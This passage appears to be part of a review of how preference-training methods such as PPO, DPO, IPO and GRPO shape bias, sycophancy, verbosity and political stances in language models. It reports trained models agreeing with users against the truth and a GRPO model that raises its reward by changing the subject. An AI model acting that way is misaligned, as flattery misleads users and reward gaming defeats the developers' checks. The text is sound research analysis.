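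Tests with survey questions gave mixed results. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and altered them in ways known to shift people's answers. For example, they changed a neutral question about national unity to begin with "Wouldn't you agree". They also added typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. The set had 2,578 question pairs, and each model answered every question 50 times.

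Ganguli and colleagues' training made models less prone to stereotypes, but the results for Llama 2 were mixed. Its chat versions, which had gone through both SFT and RLHF, reacted less than the base versions to leading questions and to swaps between "allow" and "forbid". They reacted more when a rating scale lost its middle option, and they were more sensitive to typos, which should not affect answers. Typos significantly changed the answers of both versions in 29 comparisons. The chat model changed more in 23 of them, and the effect was 81% larger on average.

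These results can all be true, because each test measures a different behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of what caused the changes. Tjuatja and colleagues compared base models with models that had received both SFT and RLHF. They found no clear effect in a version of Llama 2 70B that had only instruction tuning, but that version was trained on a different dataset. Ganguli and colleagues did not test a base model or an SFT-only model, so their results cover only the RLHF after the first 50 steps.

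The training data may also explain part of Ganguli and colleagues' result. Their model's bias scores on BBQ were already low for gender, race and sexual orientation, even without an instruction to avoid bias. They suggest this is because the people who wrote hostile prompts for the training data often targeted those topics. If so, another algorithm trained on the same data might have produced similarly low scores.

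### Biases that begin in pretraining

Base Mistral's jump on the certainty effect suggests that tuning may reveal a bias instead of creating it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping datasets between two models. Their developers had tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting 12 models.

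Itzhak and colleagues found that models' bias profiles depended more on the base model than on the tuning dataset, which is some evidence against the tuning data being their source. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by dataset and 0.014 when grouped at random. The same ordering held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

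Tuning still affected the size of each bias. It moved belief bias on valid arguments in opposite directions in T5 and OLMo, from −0.03 in the base model to 0.50 for T5 after tuning on Flan, and from 0.04 to −0.32 for OLMo after tuning on Tulu-2. Most of the models kept the direction of their base model when tuned on the other dataset. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent tendency and that tuning affects how strongly it appears. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), which may have limited what the models could learn from a new dataset. The results for the Llama 2 and Mistral versions, which had gone through full training, make this less of a worry.

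Random seeds also changed the results. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one with the same data and settings. A small difference between one PPO-trained model and one DPO-trained model could therefore be chance. The experiment included neither PPO nor DPO, so it doesn't measure how much bias preference training adds. But it makes comparisons between assistants with different base models hard to trust, since much of the difference may predate preference training.

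### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

In April 2024, Li and colleagues applied PPO and DPO to five open base models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. For each size, the researchers tested the base model and versions trained with SFT, PPO and DPO.

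The five tests measured these behaviours:

- **Toxicity.** The model continued about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text, five times each. An automatic detector, Perspective API, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the worst score for each opening.
- **Stereotype agreement.** The prompts were 1,152 statements, which combined 24 demographic groups with 16 stereotypes in three wordings. The model had to answer whether it agreed, and the score is the share of statements for which "Yes" was more probable than "No" as the first word.
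- **Machine ethics.** The model judged 983 short descriptions of immoral acts, such as looking at another student's exam. The score is the share for which it gave a higher probability to "No" when asked whether the act was wrong.
- **Truthfulness.** The model chose among about five answers to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.
- **Privacy.** The prompt contained personal details, such as phone numbers, and said that they were private. The user then asked for one of them, and the score is the share of requests in which the model revealed it.

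The table shows results for the largest model with an ordinary system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation). Lower scores are better on every measure except truthfulness.

| Test | Base model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, worst of five | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.497 |
| Stereotype agreement | 0.375 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| Immoral acts not called wrong | 0.378 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.539 |
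| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Private details revealed | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% |

DPO beat PPO on every test except ethics, but its lead varied widely and was very small on privacy. All four versions of the 6.9B model revealed a private detail more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO improves privacy, but their evidence comes from smaller models. DPO reduced the rate of disclosure from 82.4% to 16.5% in the 2.8B model but raised it from 17.4% to 27.4% in the 70M model.

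The toxicity results favour DPO more consistently. At 2.8B, the score was 0.480 for the base model, 0.618 after PPO and 0.396 after DPO. For harmless sentence openings, the differences between methods were too small for readers to notice. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's higher toxicity partly to a narrower range of outputs, but this fits poorly with their other figures. If a model's five continuations are more alike, the most toxic should be closer to the average. In the 6.9B model, that gap grew from 0.093 before training to 0.143 after PPO. They also trained a small classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal state, and its accuracy was slightly higher for the PPO-trained model than for the base model (81.1% against 78.4%). This is a correlation and doesn't explain why PPO had that effect.

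Some of the truthfulness scores are too low to reflect false beliefs alone. With about five options per question, guessing would score roughly 20%. The 2.8B model scored 36.8% before training, 13.8% after SFT and 10.2% after PPO, and the two smallest models scored 0% after either stage. The model had to repeat the correct option from a list, and many of the failed replies probably repeated none of the options, so the test partly measures whether a model still follows the format.

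### What a "Yes" measures

PPO's score of 1.000 on stereotype agreement exaggerates how strongly the model agrees, because the score counts how often "Yes" is more probable than "No" and ignores by how much. A model that slightly favours "Yes" on every statement scores 1, and one that slightly favours "No" on every statement scores 0. The test also has no neutral answer, whereas BBQ lets the model choose "can't be determined".

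The statements are all stereotypes, with no harmless or opposite statements for comparison, so a model that had simply become more likely to say "Yes" would score as more biased. The ethics test helps check this, because "Yes" is the correct answer to all 983 questions. The next table gives both results as the share of questions on which "Yes" was more probable.

| Model | "Yes" to stereotypes | "Yes, this act is wrong" |
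|---|---|---|
| 2.8B base | 25% | 3% |
| 2.8B SFT | 91% | 52% |
| 2.8B PPO | 100% | 79% |
| 2.8B DPO | 75% | 2% |
| 6.9B base | 38% | 62% |
| 6.9B SFT | 86% | 79% |
| 6.9B PPO | 100% | 80% |
| 6.9B DPO | 80% | 46% |

SFT and PPO raised the share of "Yes" answers on both tests. A general drift towards "Yes" could explain both the apparent worsening in stereotyping and the apparent improvement in ethics. DPO also made "Yes" much more common for stereotypes, but at 6.9B it made "Yes" less common for immoral acts.

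Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness half of the HH data makes models more likely to agree with the user. DPO's results fit this quite well. The user claims to have committed the immoral acts, so "No, it wasn't wrong" may be the more agreeable reply. DPO could then have taught the model to please the user on both tests, which would be sycophancy more than prejudice. The experiment does not test this directly. A direct test would ask the same questions about other people's acts and include statements that contradict the stereotypes.

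A system prompt telling the model to prefer biased and disrespectful language also raised the untrained 6.9B model's agreement with the stereotypes from 0.375 to 0.995, about as large a change as SFT and PPO produced together. With this prompt, every version of the two largest models agreed with nearly all the stereotypes, and the training method made no visible difference.

### Where DPO started

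PPO in this experiment started from the SFT model. Li and colleagues do not say in the 2024 version whether DPO did too, but their figures suggest that it started from the base model. At 2.8B, the ethics score was 0.969 for the base model, 0.477 after SFT and 0.978 after DPO. TruthfulQA accuracy for the same three models was 36.8%, 13.8% and 34.1%. If DPO had started from the SFT model, it would have had to reverse almost all of SFT's effect on both tests and finish near the base model's scores by coincidence.

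If DPO did start from the base model, the experiment compared DPO alone with SFT followed by PPO. For the 6.9B model, SFT raised agreement with stereotypes by 0.485 and PPO added another 0.140, while DPO without SFT raised it by 0.426. PPO's final score was higher than DPO's, but SFT had already caused more than three quarters of the increase. At 2.8B, SFT accounted for an even larger share, 0.658 of a total rise of 0.747. Agreement after PPO reached the scale's maximum of 1.000 in both models, so PPO's own effect could be larger than measured.

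The ethics result has a similar explanation. DPO did worse than PPO, but nearly all of the 6.9B PPO model's improvement came from SFT, which lowered the score from 0.378 to 0.211. PPO then lowered it only to 0.205. DPO's poor result may therefore reflect the lack of an SFT stage as well as any effect of its loss function.

The ranking also changed with model size. DPO produced less stereotype agreement than PPO at 70M, 2.8B and 6.9B, and more at 160M and 410M. Even the base models varied erratically, scoring 0.689 at 160M, 0.138 at 410M and 0.253 at 2.8B. Li and colleagues report a single result for each combination of model and method, so we can't tell how much these numbers would change with another random seed. They also used the recommended settings for each method, so the penalties may have differed in strength.

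### What changed in the revised version

Li and colleagues presented the revised paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2025. They start PPO and DPO from the same SFT model and test the models before training, after SFT and after preference training, so they can measure the effect of each stage separately. Agreement with stereotypes rises from below 0.4 to above 0.8 under both methods, and SFT causes most of the increase. DPO's apparent advantage on this test in 2024 largely disappears.

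| | April 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 70M, 160M, 410M, 2.8B and 6.9B | Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B; Llama-7B |
| Starting point for DPO | Not stated, probably the base model | The same SFT model as PPO |
| Scoring of stereotype agreement | Whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable first word | The written answer, classed as Yes, No or Neutral |
| Agreement before training | 0.375 (6.9B) | Below 0.4 |
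| Agreement after PPO and DPO | 1.000 and 0.801 (6.9B) | Above 0.8 for both |

The new starting point is the most likely reason for the change. In the 2024 version, the 6.9B model's agreement was already 0.860 after SFT. To finish much lower, DPO would have to undo much of what SFT taught. The HH pairs provide little training signal for this, because few of them concern stereotypes directly and training on the helpful answers may reinforce agreement. DPO's penalty also discourages such a large change.

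The new scoring, by contrast, probably lowered agreement scores or left them unchanged in most cases, because it counts evasive answers as neutral. The old method counted them as agreement whenever "Yes" was even slightly more probable than "No". This could explain a lower score for PPO, but not why DPO's agreement remained so high. The choice of models matters less, because the 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia models appear in both versions and adding Llama-7B cannot explain a change in their results.

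This is all inference, because the starting point, the scoring and the set of models changed together. Scoring the 2024 DPO models with the 2025 method would show how much of the difference came from each. Until someone does that, the 2025 result deserves more weight in comparing PPO with DPO, because only that version clearly gives both methods the same starting point.

It also fits the theoretical prediction that switching from PPO to DPO does not remove a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for agreement. Besides its large effect on stereotypes, SFT was also the main source of the values that models expressed in the experiments described in the next section.

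### How far the results carry over

The models in both versions had at most about 7 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues found that asking a model to avoid stereotypes began to work at around 22 billion. Li and colleagues' models may therefore have been too small to make much use of the ordinary system prompt, which told them to follow human morals. A larger model might respond to that instruction after training with either method, or might gain more from one method than from the other.

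The HH data similarly limits the results. Its pairs train models to be generally helpful and harmless, and Li and colleagues point out that such data can conflict with more specific goals like privacy. A dataset with many comparisons about stereotypes could lower agreement with them under both PPO and DPO. A later section covers experiments that tried this, along with audits of dialect and gender bias in DPO-trained models.

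PPO also depended on a reward model. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues used an existing one, built on the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, that picked the preferred answer about 69% of the time. In theory, a weak reward model favours DPO, yet stereotype agreement still rose above 0.8 under DPO. That prediction may not apply here, because one-word verdicts on stereotypes are not much like the HH dialogues.

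The format may matter most to anyone applying these results to a real assistant. People seldom ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a crude generalisation about an ethnic group. They ask for a job reference, a story or advice about a tenant, and a stereotype can shape the answer even when there is no statement to agree with. A model could reject all 1,152 statements and still write an applicant a weaker reference because of a stereotype.

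## Experiments on length, agreement and political values

Li and colleagues measured how PPO and DPO changed a model, but their design could not show which preferences in the HH pairs each method had learned. To find that out, researchers have to measure a preference in the data or add one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much annotators reward agreement with the user. Bhatia and colleagues added a preference by generating pairs of answers for and against political positions, then switched which side counted as chosen. DPO moved models much further than PPO in most of those tests, but its learning rate was also 20 times as high.

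Length comes first here, because it shows most simply how a habit of the annotators can become a habit of the model.

### How a preference for length reaches the model

One pair, like the two replies to the student's email, is not enough to tell whether length decided the choice. But if longer answers win often enough across a dataset, length becomes a good predictor of the label. Bhatia and colleagues examined two standard datasets, HH and UltraFeedback (a large collection of rated model answers), and found that most pairs differ mainly in things like verbosity, tone or writing style.

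Suppose annotators compare two equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward gap is again $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum that PPO and DPO share multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. If the reward keeps rising at the same rate, the odds of an answer with 200 extra words are multiplied by about 3,300. The starting model may seldom write that much, which limits the effect, but the average length still goes up.

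PPO learns to produce longer answers through the reward model, just as it could learn to favour apologies. If the reward model has simply learned to score longer answers higher, answers can become longer than any in the preference pairs.

DPO makes answers longer by changing where they stop. Every answer ends with a marker that stops generation. DPO lowers the probability of the tokens in a short rejected answer, including its early end marker, and raises the probability of continuing when the chosen answer is long. Long answers also have more effect on the loss, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A change of 0.02 in each token's log-probability moves the log-ratio of a 300-token answer by 6 and that of a 100-token answer by 2. DPO can therefore fit many preference pairs by making a small change to each token in long chosen answers, without improving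 the content much.

Standard DPO generates no text during training, so a developer who watches only the loss may not notice that the model's answers are getting longer. PPO generates samples at every step, and their average length is easy to track.

The penalty on agreement from the theory section also works for length. For each word in an answer, the developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the PPO reward. In DPO, the correction adds $\lambda(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the difference in implicit rewards, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the numbers of words in the chosen and rejected answers. In the example, $\lambda=0.0041$ cancels the preference for longer answers. If the chosen answer is 100 words longer, the added term is 0.41, which gives that answer a 60% predicted probability of being preferred before training starts.

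A flat length penalty penalises useful detail as much as padding, which is a problem for questions that need long answers. Developers can instead select pairs whose two answers are about equally long, which helps with either DPO or PPO but discards the other pairs. SimPO's averaging over tokens removes the extra weight of long answers in the loss, but the data still reflects the annotators' preference for longer answers.

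Length is hard to correct because longer answers are often better, and other unwanted features can also accompany quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that when better answers tended to show a bias, both PPO and DPO raised the share of answers showing it from about 19% to 100%.

### How much annotators reward agreement

Agreement with the user is another feature that labels can reward without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Each feature $\phi_i$ took the value 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. They then fitted

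$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the annotators' choices. This is Bradley-Terry with the reward gap written as a weighted sum of named features.

The fitted model, which used 23 named features, correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. The named features captured nearly as much of the annotators' behaviour as the reward model did, so their weights are worth taking seriously.

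With other features equal, a single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred a response by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though its exact rank depended on the analysis settings. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

A weak penalty enlarges even a six-point difference, as in the tone example. Suppose an answer that matches the user's beliefs wins 56% of the time against one that is otherwise the same. At the optimum for $\beta=0.1$, a model that initially matched the user's beliefs half the time would match them 92% of the time, and one that started at 10% would end at 55%.

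The calculation leaves out the preference for truth. When the user is wrong about a fact, the answer that matches their belief is usually less truthful, so the weights on agreement and truth have opposite effects. When someone asks for an opinion on a poem or a political argument, there may be no fact to counter the preference for agreement. Training on this data might therefore increase agreement most on questions of taste and opinion.

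GPT-4 judged the features used in the regression, including which answer was more truthful, and may have judged some wrongly. A feature outside the 23 could also explain part of the apparent preference for agreement. Still, the result supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that the helpfulness half of HH teaches models to agree.

Sharma and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling to optimise answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, which fits the theoretical result that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on how the reward model scores agreeing answers. They then gave the same reward model a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-N sampling with this version produced more truthful answers, so the ordinary version had been ranking less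 truthful answers above truthful ones that were available.

In their tests of finished assistants, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer, and a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, but usually after SFT, so the results can't show how much of the sycophancy came from reinforcement learning. The experiments didn't include DPO, but they did find an incentive to agree in the preference pairs themselves, and DPO trains directly on such pairs.

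### Measuring a model's political stance

Political values allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can write two opposing answers and choose which one to label as preferred. Bhatia and colleagues began with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. They turned these into questions, grouped them by subject and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is whether we should close the gates and stop immigration.

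Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The average of these probabilities over all of a model's answers on a topic was the model's "value" on that topic. If the average probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.50 during a training stage, the drift is 0.20.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a much larger sample. Agreement is good, but the judgements could still contain enough errors that a drift of a few hundredths means little.

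The base models were Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). SFT on WildChat made all of them more neutral, and SFT on Alpaca often made them more supportive. For example, when asked whether schools may teach children about different gender identities, the WildChat version of Llama 3 8B began its answer with a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions, while the Alpaca version began with "Yes".

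These tendencies match the training data. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to the fact that GPT-3.5 wrote its answers, which often didn't take sides. The change also came early, with the 3B Llama model close to its most extreme stance on most topics after 9% of its training on WildChat.

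### Standard preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models, using about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH. They conclude that preference training causes little or no drift in values. The next table compares changes in the probability of a neutral answer. The SFT column is for Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat. The other columns are for UltraFeedback, probably with the same model, though the paper does not name it beside those figures.

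| Topic | SFT | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The conclusion holds well for abortion, where SFT moved the model far more than any later training did, but it is too strong for climate change. If the columns do describe one model, PPO undid most of SFT's shift towards neutrality on climate change, and SimPO undid nearly all of it.

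The methods also differed in which stance replaced the lost neutrality. Under PPO and SimPO, it was almost always support. On climate change, for example, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Under DPO, it was mostly opposition on climate change and immigration, where opposition rose by 0.10 on each, and about equal parts support and opposition on abortion. Nobody designed UltraFeedback to teach these shifts, so they are biases in the sense used here. Averaged over the three topics, DPO's loss of neutrality (0.12) was about the same as PPO's (0.11).

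To explain why the shifts were not larger, Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of the two answers in each pair. They treated each answer's three stance probabilities as a point and measured the distance between the points, which ranges from 0 for identical stances to about 1.4 for a fully supportive and a fully opposing answer. Most distances in both datasets were very small. When both answers take the same view of immigration, the pair provides little training signal to change the model's stance.

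In a 2026 post, Josh Engels and others similarly found that SFT was the main source of safety behaviour in Google's Gemini.

### Pairs with opposite values

If this explanation is right, preference training will change a model's values when the two answers in a pair clearly disagree. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH on the 11 topics. They instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write two answers to each prompt, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always labelled as chosen. The other version used the same answers with the labels swapped.

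The table gives the change in the probability of the favoured stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the paper's figures for each topic.

| SFT model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
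| Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The Alpaca rows don't name a model because the paper reports identical stance changes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, to two decimal places. Two different models would not produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error, and the results are evidence about only one model.

DPO training gave the WildChat models the new values, but PPO training had little effect. The difference was most striking on abortion, where DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 with one set of labels and its opposition by 0.90 with the other, although the texts were the same. PPO changed neither stance by more than 0.01.

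The preference labels favoured this shift, so a larger shift is not itself a bias, but it indicates how strongly each method would pass on a slant that a developer had overlooked. The WildChat results suggest that if a developer's preference pairs were slanted, PPO would pass on less of the slant than DPO. On Alpaca, however, PPO increased opposition by more than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics, with its largest increase, 0.54, on economic and social policy.

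Results for a few topics are hard to interpret. When the chosen answers opposed racism, DPO raised the Llama model's measured support for racism by 0.18 and its opposition by 0.15. The topic given to GPT-4o was just the word "racism", and it may have classified support for anti-racist measures as support for racism.

### Why the methods diverged

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the divergence penalty. The penalty does play a part, since PPO changed values more when they weakened it, but it cannot be the whole explanation. PPO changed the Alpaca model's values substantially even with a penalty in place. PPO's standard penalty was also weaker than DPO's ($\beta=0.05$ against 0.1), so at the optimum PPO should have changed values more than DPO.

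PPO trains on answers the model itself samples, which may explain more. A model trained on WildChat mostly gives neutral answers to political questions. The reward model learned from pairs in which both answers took a side, so it had little basis for ranking one neutral answer above another. PPO can reinforce an opposing answer only after the model has written one. On all 11 topics, both small models gave opposing answers more often after SFT on Alpaca than after SFT on WildChat, so PPO had more of them to reinforce. DPO can learn from opposing answers the model has never written, because they are already in the dataset.

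According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strongly amplifies a stance that the SFT model already favours but moves the model only part of the way towards one it doesn't. They argue that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already assigns the chosen answer a high probability. This doesn't quite match the loss, because every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so every pair gets the same weight however likely its answers are.

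The formula for the shared optimum gives a simpler reason. Training multiplies the odds of a stance, which adds little probability when those odds are small. A factor of 10 raises a stance's probability from 30% to 81%, but from 2% to only 17%.

The Qwen results fit this pattern, with an average rise of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition. The Llama results fit it less well, because opposition rose slightly more than support on average. On five topics, opposition rose by more than 0.5, which makes it the majority stance. With enough training, DPO can evidently overturn what a model learned from SFT.

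Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller drifts to its target margin, arguing that the training signal fades once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by that margin. Changing the size of the margin made little difference, which they take as evidence that the form of the loss is responsible.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is a serious alternative explanation. It was $10^{-5}$ for DPO but $5\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO. The comparison with PPO is loose because its updates work differently. SimPO is much closer to DPO, since both train on fixed pairs and here used the same batch size and number of passes through the data. The 20-fold difference in learning rate could account for much of the gap between DPO and SimPO, and changing SimPO's margin would not test for this.

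The tests of $\beta$ are also inconclusive. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ kept DPO closer to the reference model, whereas the DPO loss implies that a larger $\beta$ should.

A fairer experiment would train models with each method at several learning rates, measure how far each model had moved from the reference model, and compare stances at equal distances. If DPO models still adopted the favoured stance more often than PPO models, the difference would be due to the method. If the gap closed, DPO's larger shifts in stance would mostly be due to more aggressive training, and a developer could make them as small as PPO's by lowering the learning rate.

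## Social bias: training against it, and audits of DPO-trained models

Bhatia and colleagues changed models' political stances by training on pairs of answers that clearly disagreed. Other researchers have tried this on social bias, pairing a prejudiced answer with a fair one and labelling the fair one as chosen. But most assistants are trained on general preference data such as HH, in which few pairs concern prejudice. DPO has reduced bias fairly well when trained on pairs written to oppose it. With general data, it has strengthened some prejudices and weakened others, and the result depended a good deal on whether SFT came first.

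### Pairs written to oppose bias

For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) built a dataset of about 1,100 prompts on gender, race and religion, each with a biased answer (rejected) and an unbiased one (chosen). One prompt asks the model to fill in "he" or "she" for a nurse who gave a patient medication. The biased answer is "she", because nurses are usually women, and the unbiased answer is that the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Allam wrote the first entries by hand, had GPT-4 generate more, and reviewed the additions.

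The model was Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier RLHF or bias training. Allam compared DPO with several variants, and IPO with $\beta=0.01$ had the highest accuracy on BBQ. IPO's loss for a pair is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.01$, training aims for a difference of 50 and pulls $h$ back if it goes higher. The DPO loss has no such target and keeps falling as the difference grows.

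| Test | Phi-2 | After IPO |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, all questions | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| BBQ accuracy, gender | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| BBQ accuracy, race | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| BBQ accuracy, religion | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity, BOLD, race | 0.0144 | 0.0164 |
| Toxicity, BOLD, religion | 0.0469 | 0.0613 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The overall BBQ score started below the scores for gender, race and religion, so it must include other kinds of question. It also rose by at least as much as any of the three, which means the model improved on topics missing from the training data. It may have learned to give neutral answers in general, like the one about the nurse.

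Allam's claim that the trained model beat Phi-2 on all benchmarks is true of the overall scores, but toxicity rose by 14% on BOLD's race prompts and 31% on its religion prompts. BOLD prompts a model with the start of a text about a person or group and scores the continuation. Allam also used BBQ to choose the loss and $\beta$, then reported the best BBQ score, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it is. The experiment didn't include PPO.

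Data like this is expensive to make. *C2PO* (2025) notes that training methods aimed at fairness often need manual curation or labels for demographic groups.

### IPO, PPO and GRPO against bias

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, reduced that cost by having language models write most of the data, and added the missing comparison with PPO. They extended Allam's dataset to 10,000 entries and added the openings of 10,000 online comments. Another 999 entries were short scenarios with questions whose answers aren't in the text, such as which of two women in a fight yelled a lot.

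Reddy and colleagues trained with IPO, which they label DPO, on pairs of answers to these prompts. For PPO and GRPO, they used only the prompts and a small reward model trained on 2,930 sentences that three language models had judged for bias. The table gives the results for Phi-2. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the other two tests.

| Test | Base | IPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
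| Toxicity, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO did best on all three bias tests. IPO reduced toxicity more than PPO did, but PPO answered about 45 more of the 2,600 BBQ questions correctly. None of these BBQ scores is good, given that random guessing among the three options would get 33%.

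The results for Llama 3.2 3B were weaker. IPO and PPO left its BOLD toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.0168 compared with 0.0169 before training. GRPO lowered it to 0.0125 but also lowered BBQ accuracy from 48.7% to 47.2%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few unanswerable scenarios for Llama to learn from.

TruthfulQA was the only check on general ability. Phi-2's score did not fall, but Llama scored 95.47% before training and after each method. That is so high for a model of its size that the test can't have been measuring much, and a loss could easily have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The reward model scores only bias, and it learned to give bland sentences high scores (one about a chess player's strategic play had a target of 0.96). A model can therefore raise its reward by changing the subject. Given a comment claiming that there was a jihadist in the White House, the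 GRPO-trained model continued with a remark about a friend who had been in the US Army. When instructed to fill in a blank with "he/she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend the second answer as a way to avoid assuming a gender, but it also ignores the instruction.

### Noisy rewards or a badly trained critic?

Reddy and colleagues blame PPO's weaker results on its critic. Suppose a hostile comment tends to draw biased replies, and four of the model's replies to it score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, where 1 is unbiased. If the critic predicts 0.50, all four score below the prediction, and PPO makes even the best one less likely. GRPO compares the replies with their average of 0.20, so it makes the fourth more likely. PPO would do the same if its critic predicted 0.20. Errors like this tend to cancel out over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

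Reddy and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to avoid with social bias because there is no single correct answer and rewards vary widely. They report that the critic's loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training. The standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO.

The same figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the critic had hardly learned anything. A critic that always predicted the average reward would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of the rewards, which was about 0.03 at the start of training. The reported loss was still about seven times that at the end. The two numbers may not be on the same scale, because the critic's target can include the divergence penalty, but a gap this large looks more like poor training than an impossible task.

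The tuning makes this plausible. Every method used a starting learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for three passes through the data, and Reddy and colleagues report no search for better settings. A rate that works for GRPO can be too low for a critic that has to learn a new task, so using the same rate for every method may not make the comparison fair. The tuning may also have hurt IPO, whose BBQ gain was less than 1 percentage point, compared with 15 in Allam's experiment with the same base model and learning rate, although Allam's BBQ score wasn't limited to ambiguous questions.

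GRPO also had more answers to learn from, because it sampled four for each prompt. With two, it did slightly worse than IPO on all three bias tests, and with eight it did better on all three than with four. Reddy and colleagues conclude that GRPO succeeded mainly because it compared answers within a larger group. They also tested online DPO, which barely changed the model, so sampling new answers was not enough on its own. But they did not give PPO four answers per prompt, so the extra samples could account for part of the difference between GRPO and PPO.

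The training data also differed. IPO learned from preference pairs, while PPO and GRPO learned from a reward model built on other sentences, some of them from BBQ itself. When Reddy and colleagues trained GRPO with another reward model, based on human ratings of stereotypes, its BOLD toxicity was 0.0219, almost the same as IPO's 0.0222. GRPO's large lead over IPO on BOLD therefore depended on the reward model. GRPO's BBQ accuracy stayed at 31.0%, so the algorithm may have helped more on BBQ.

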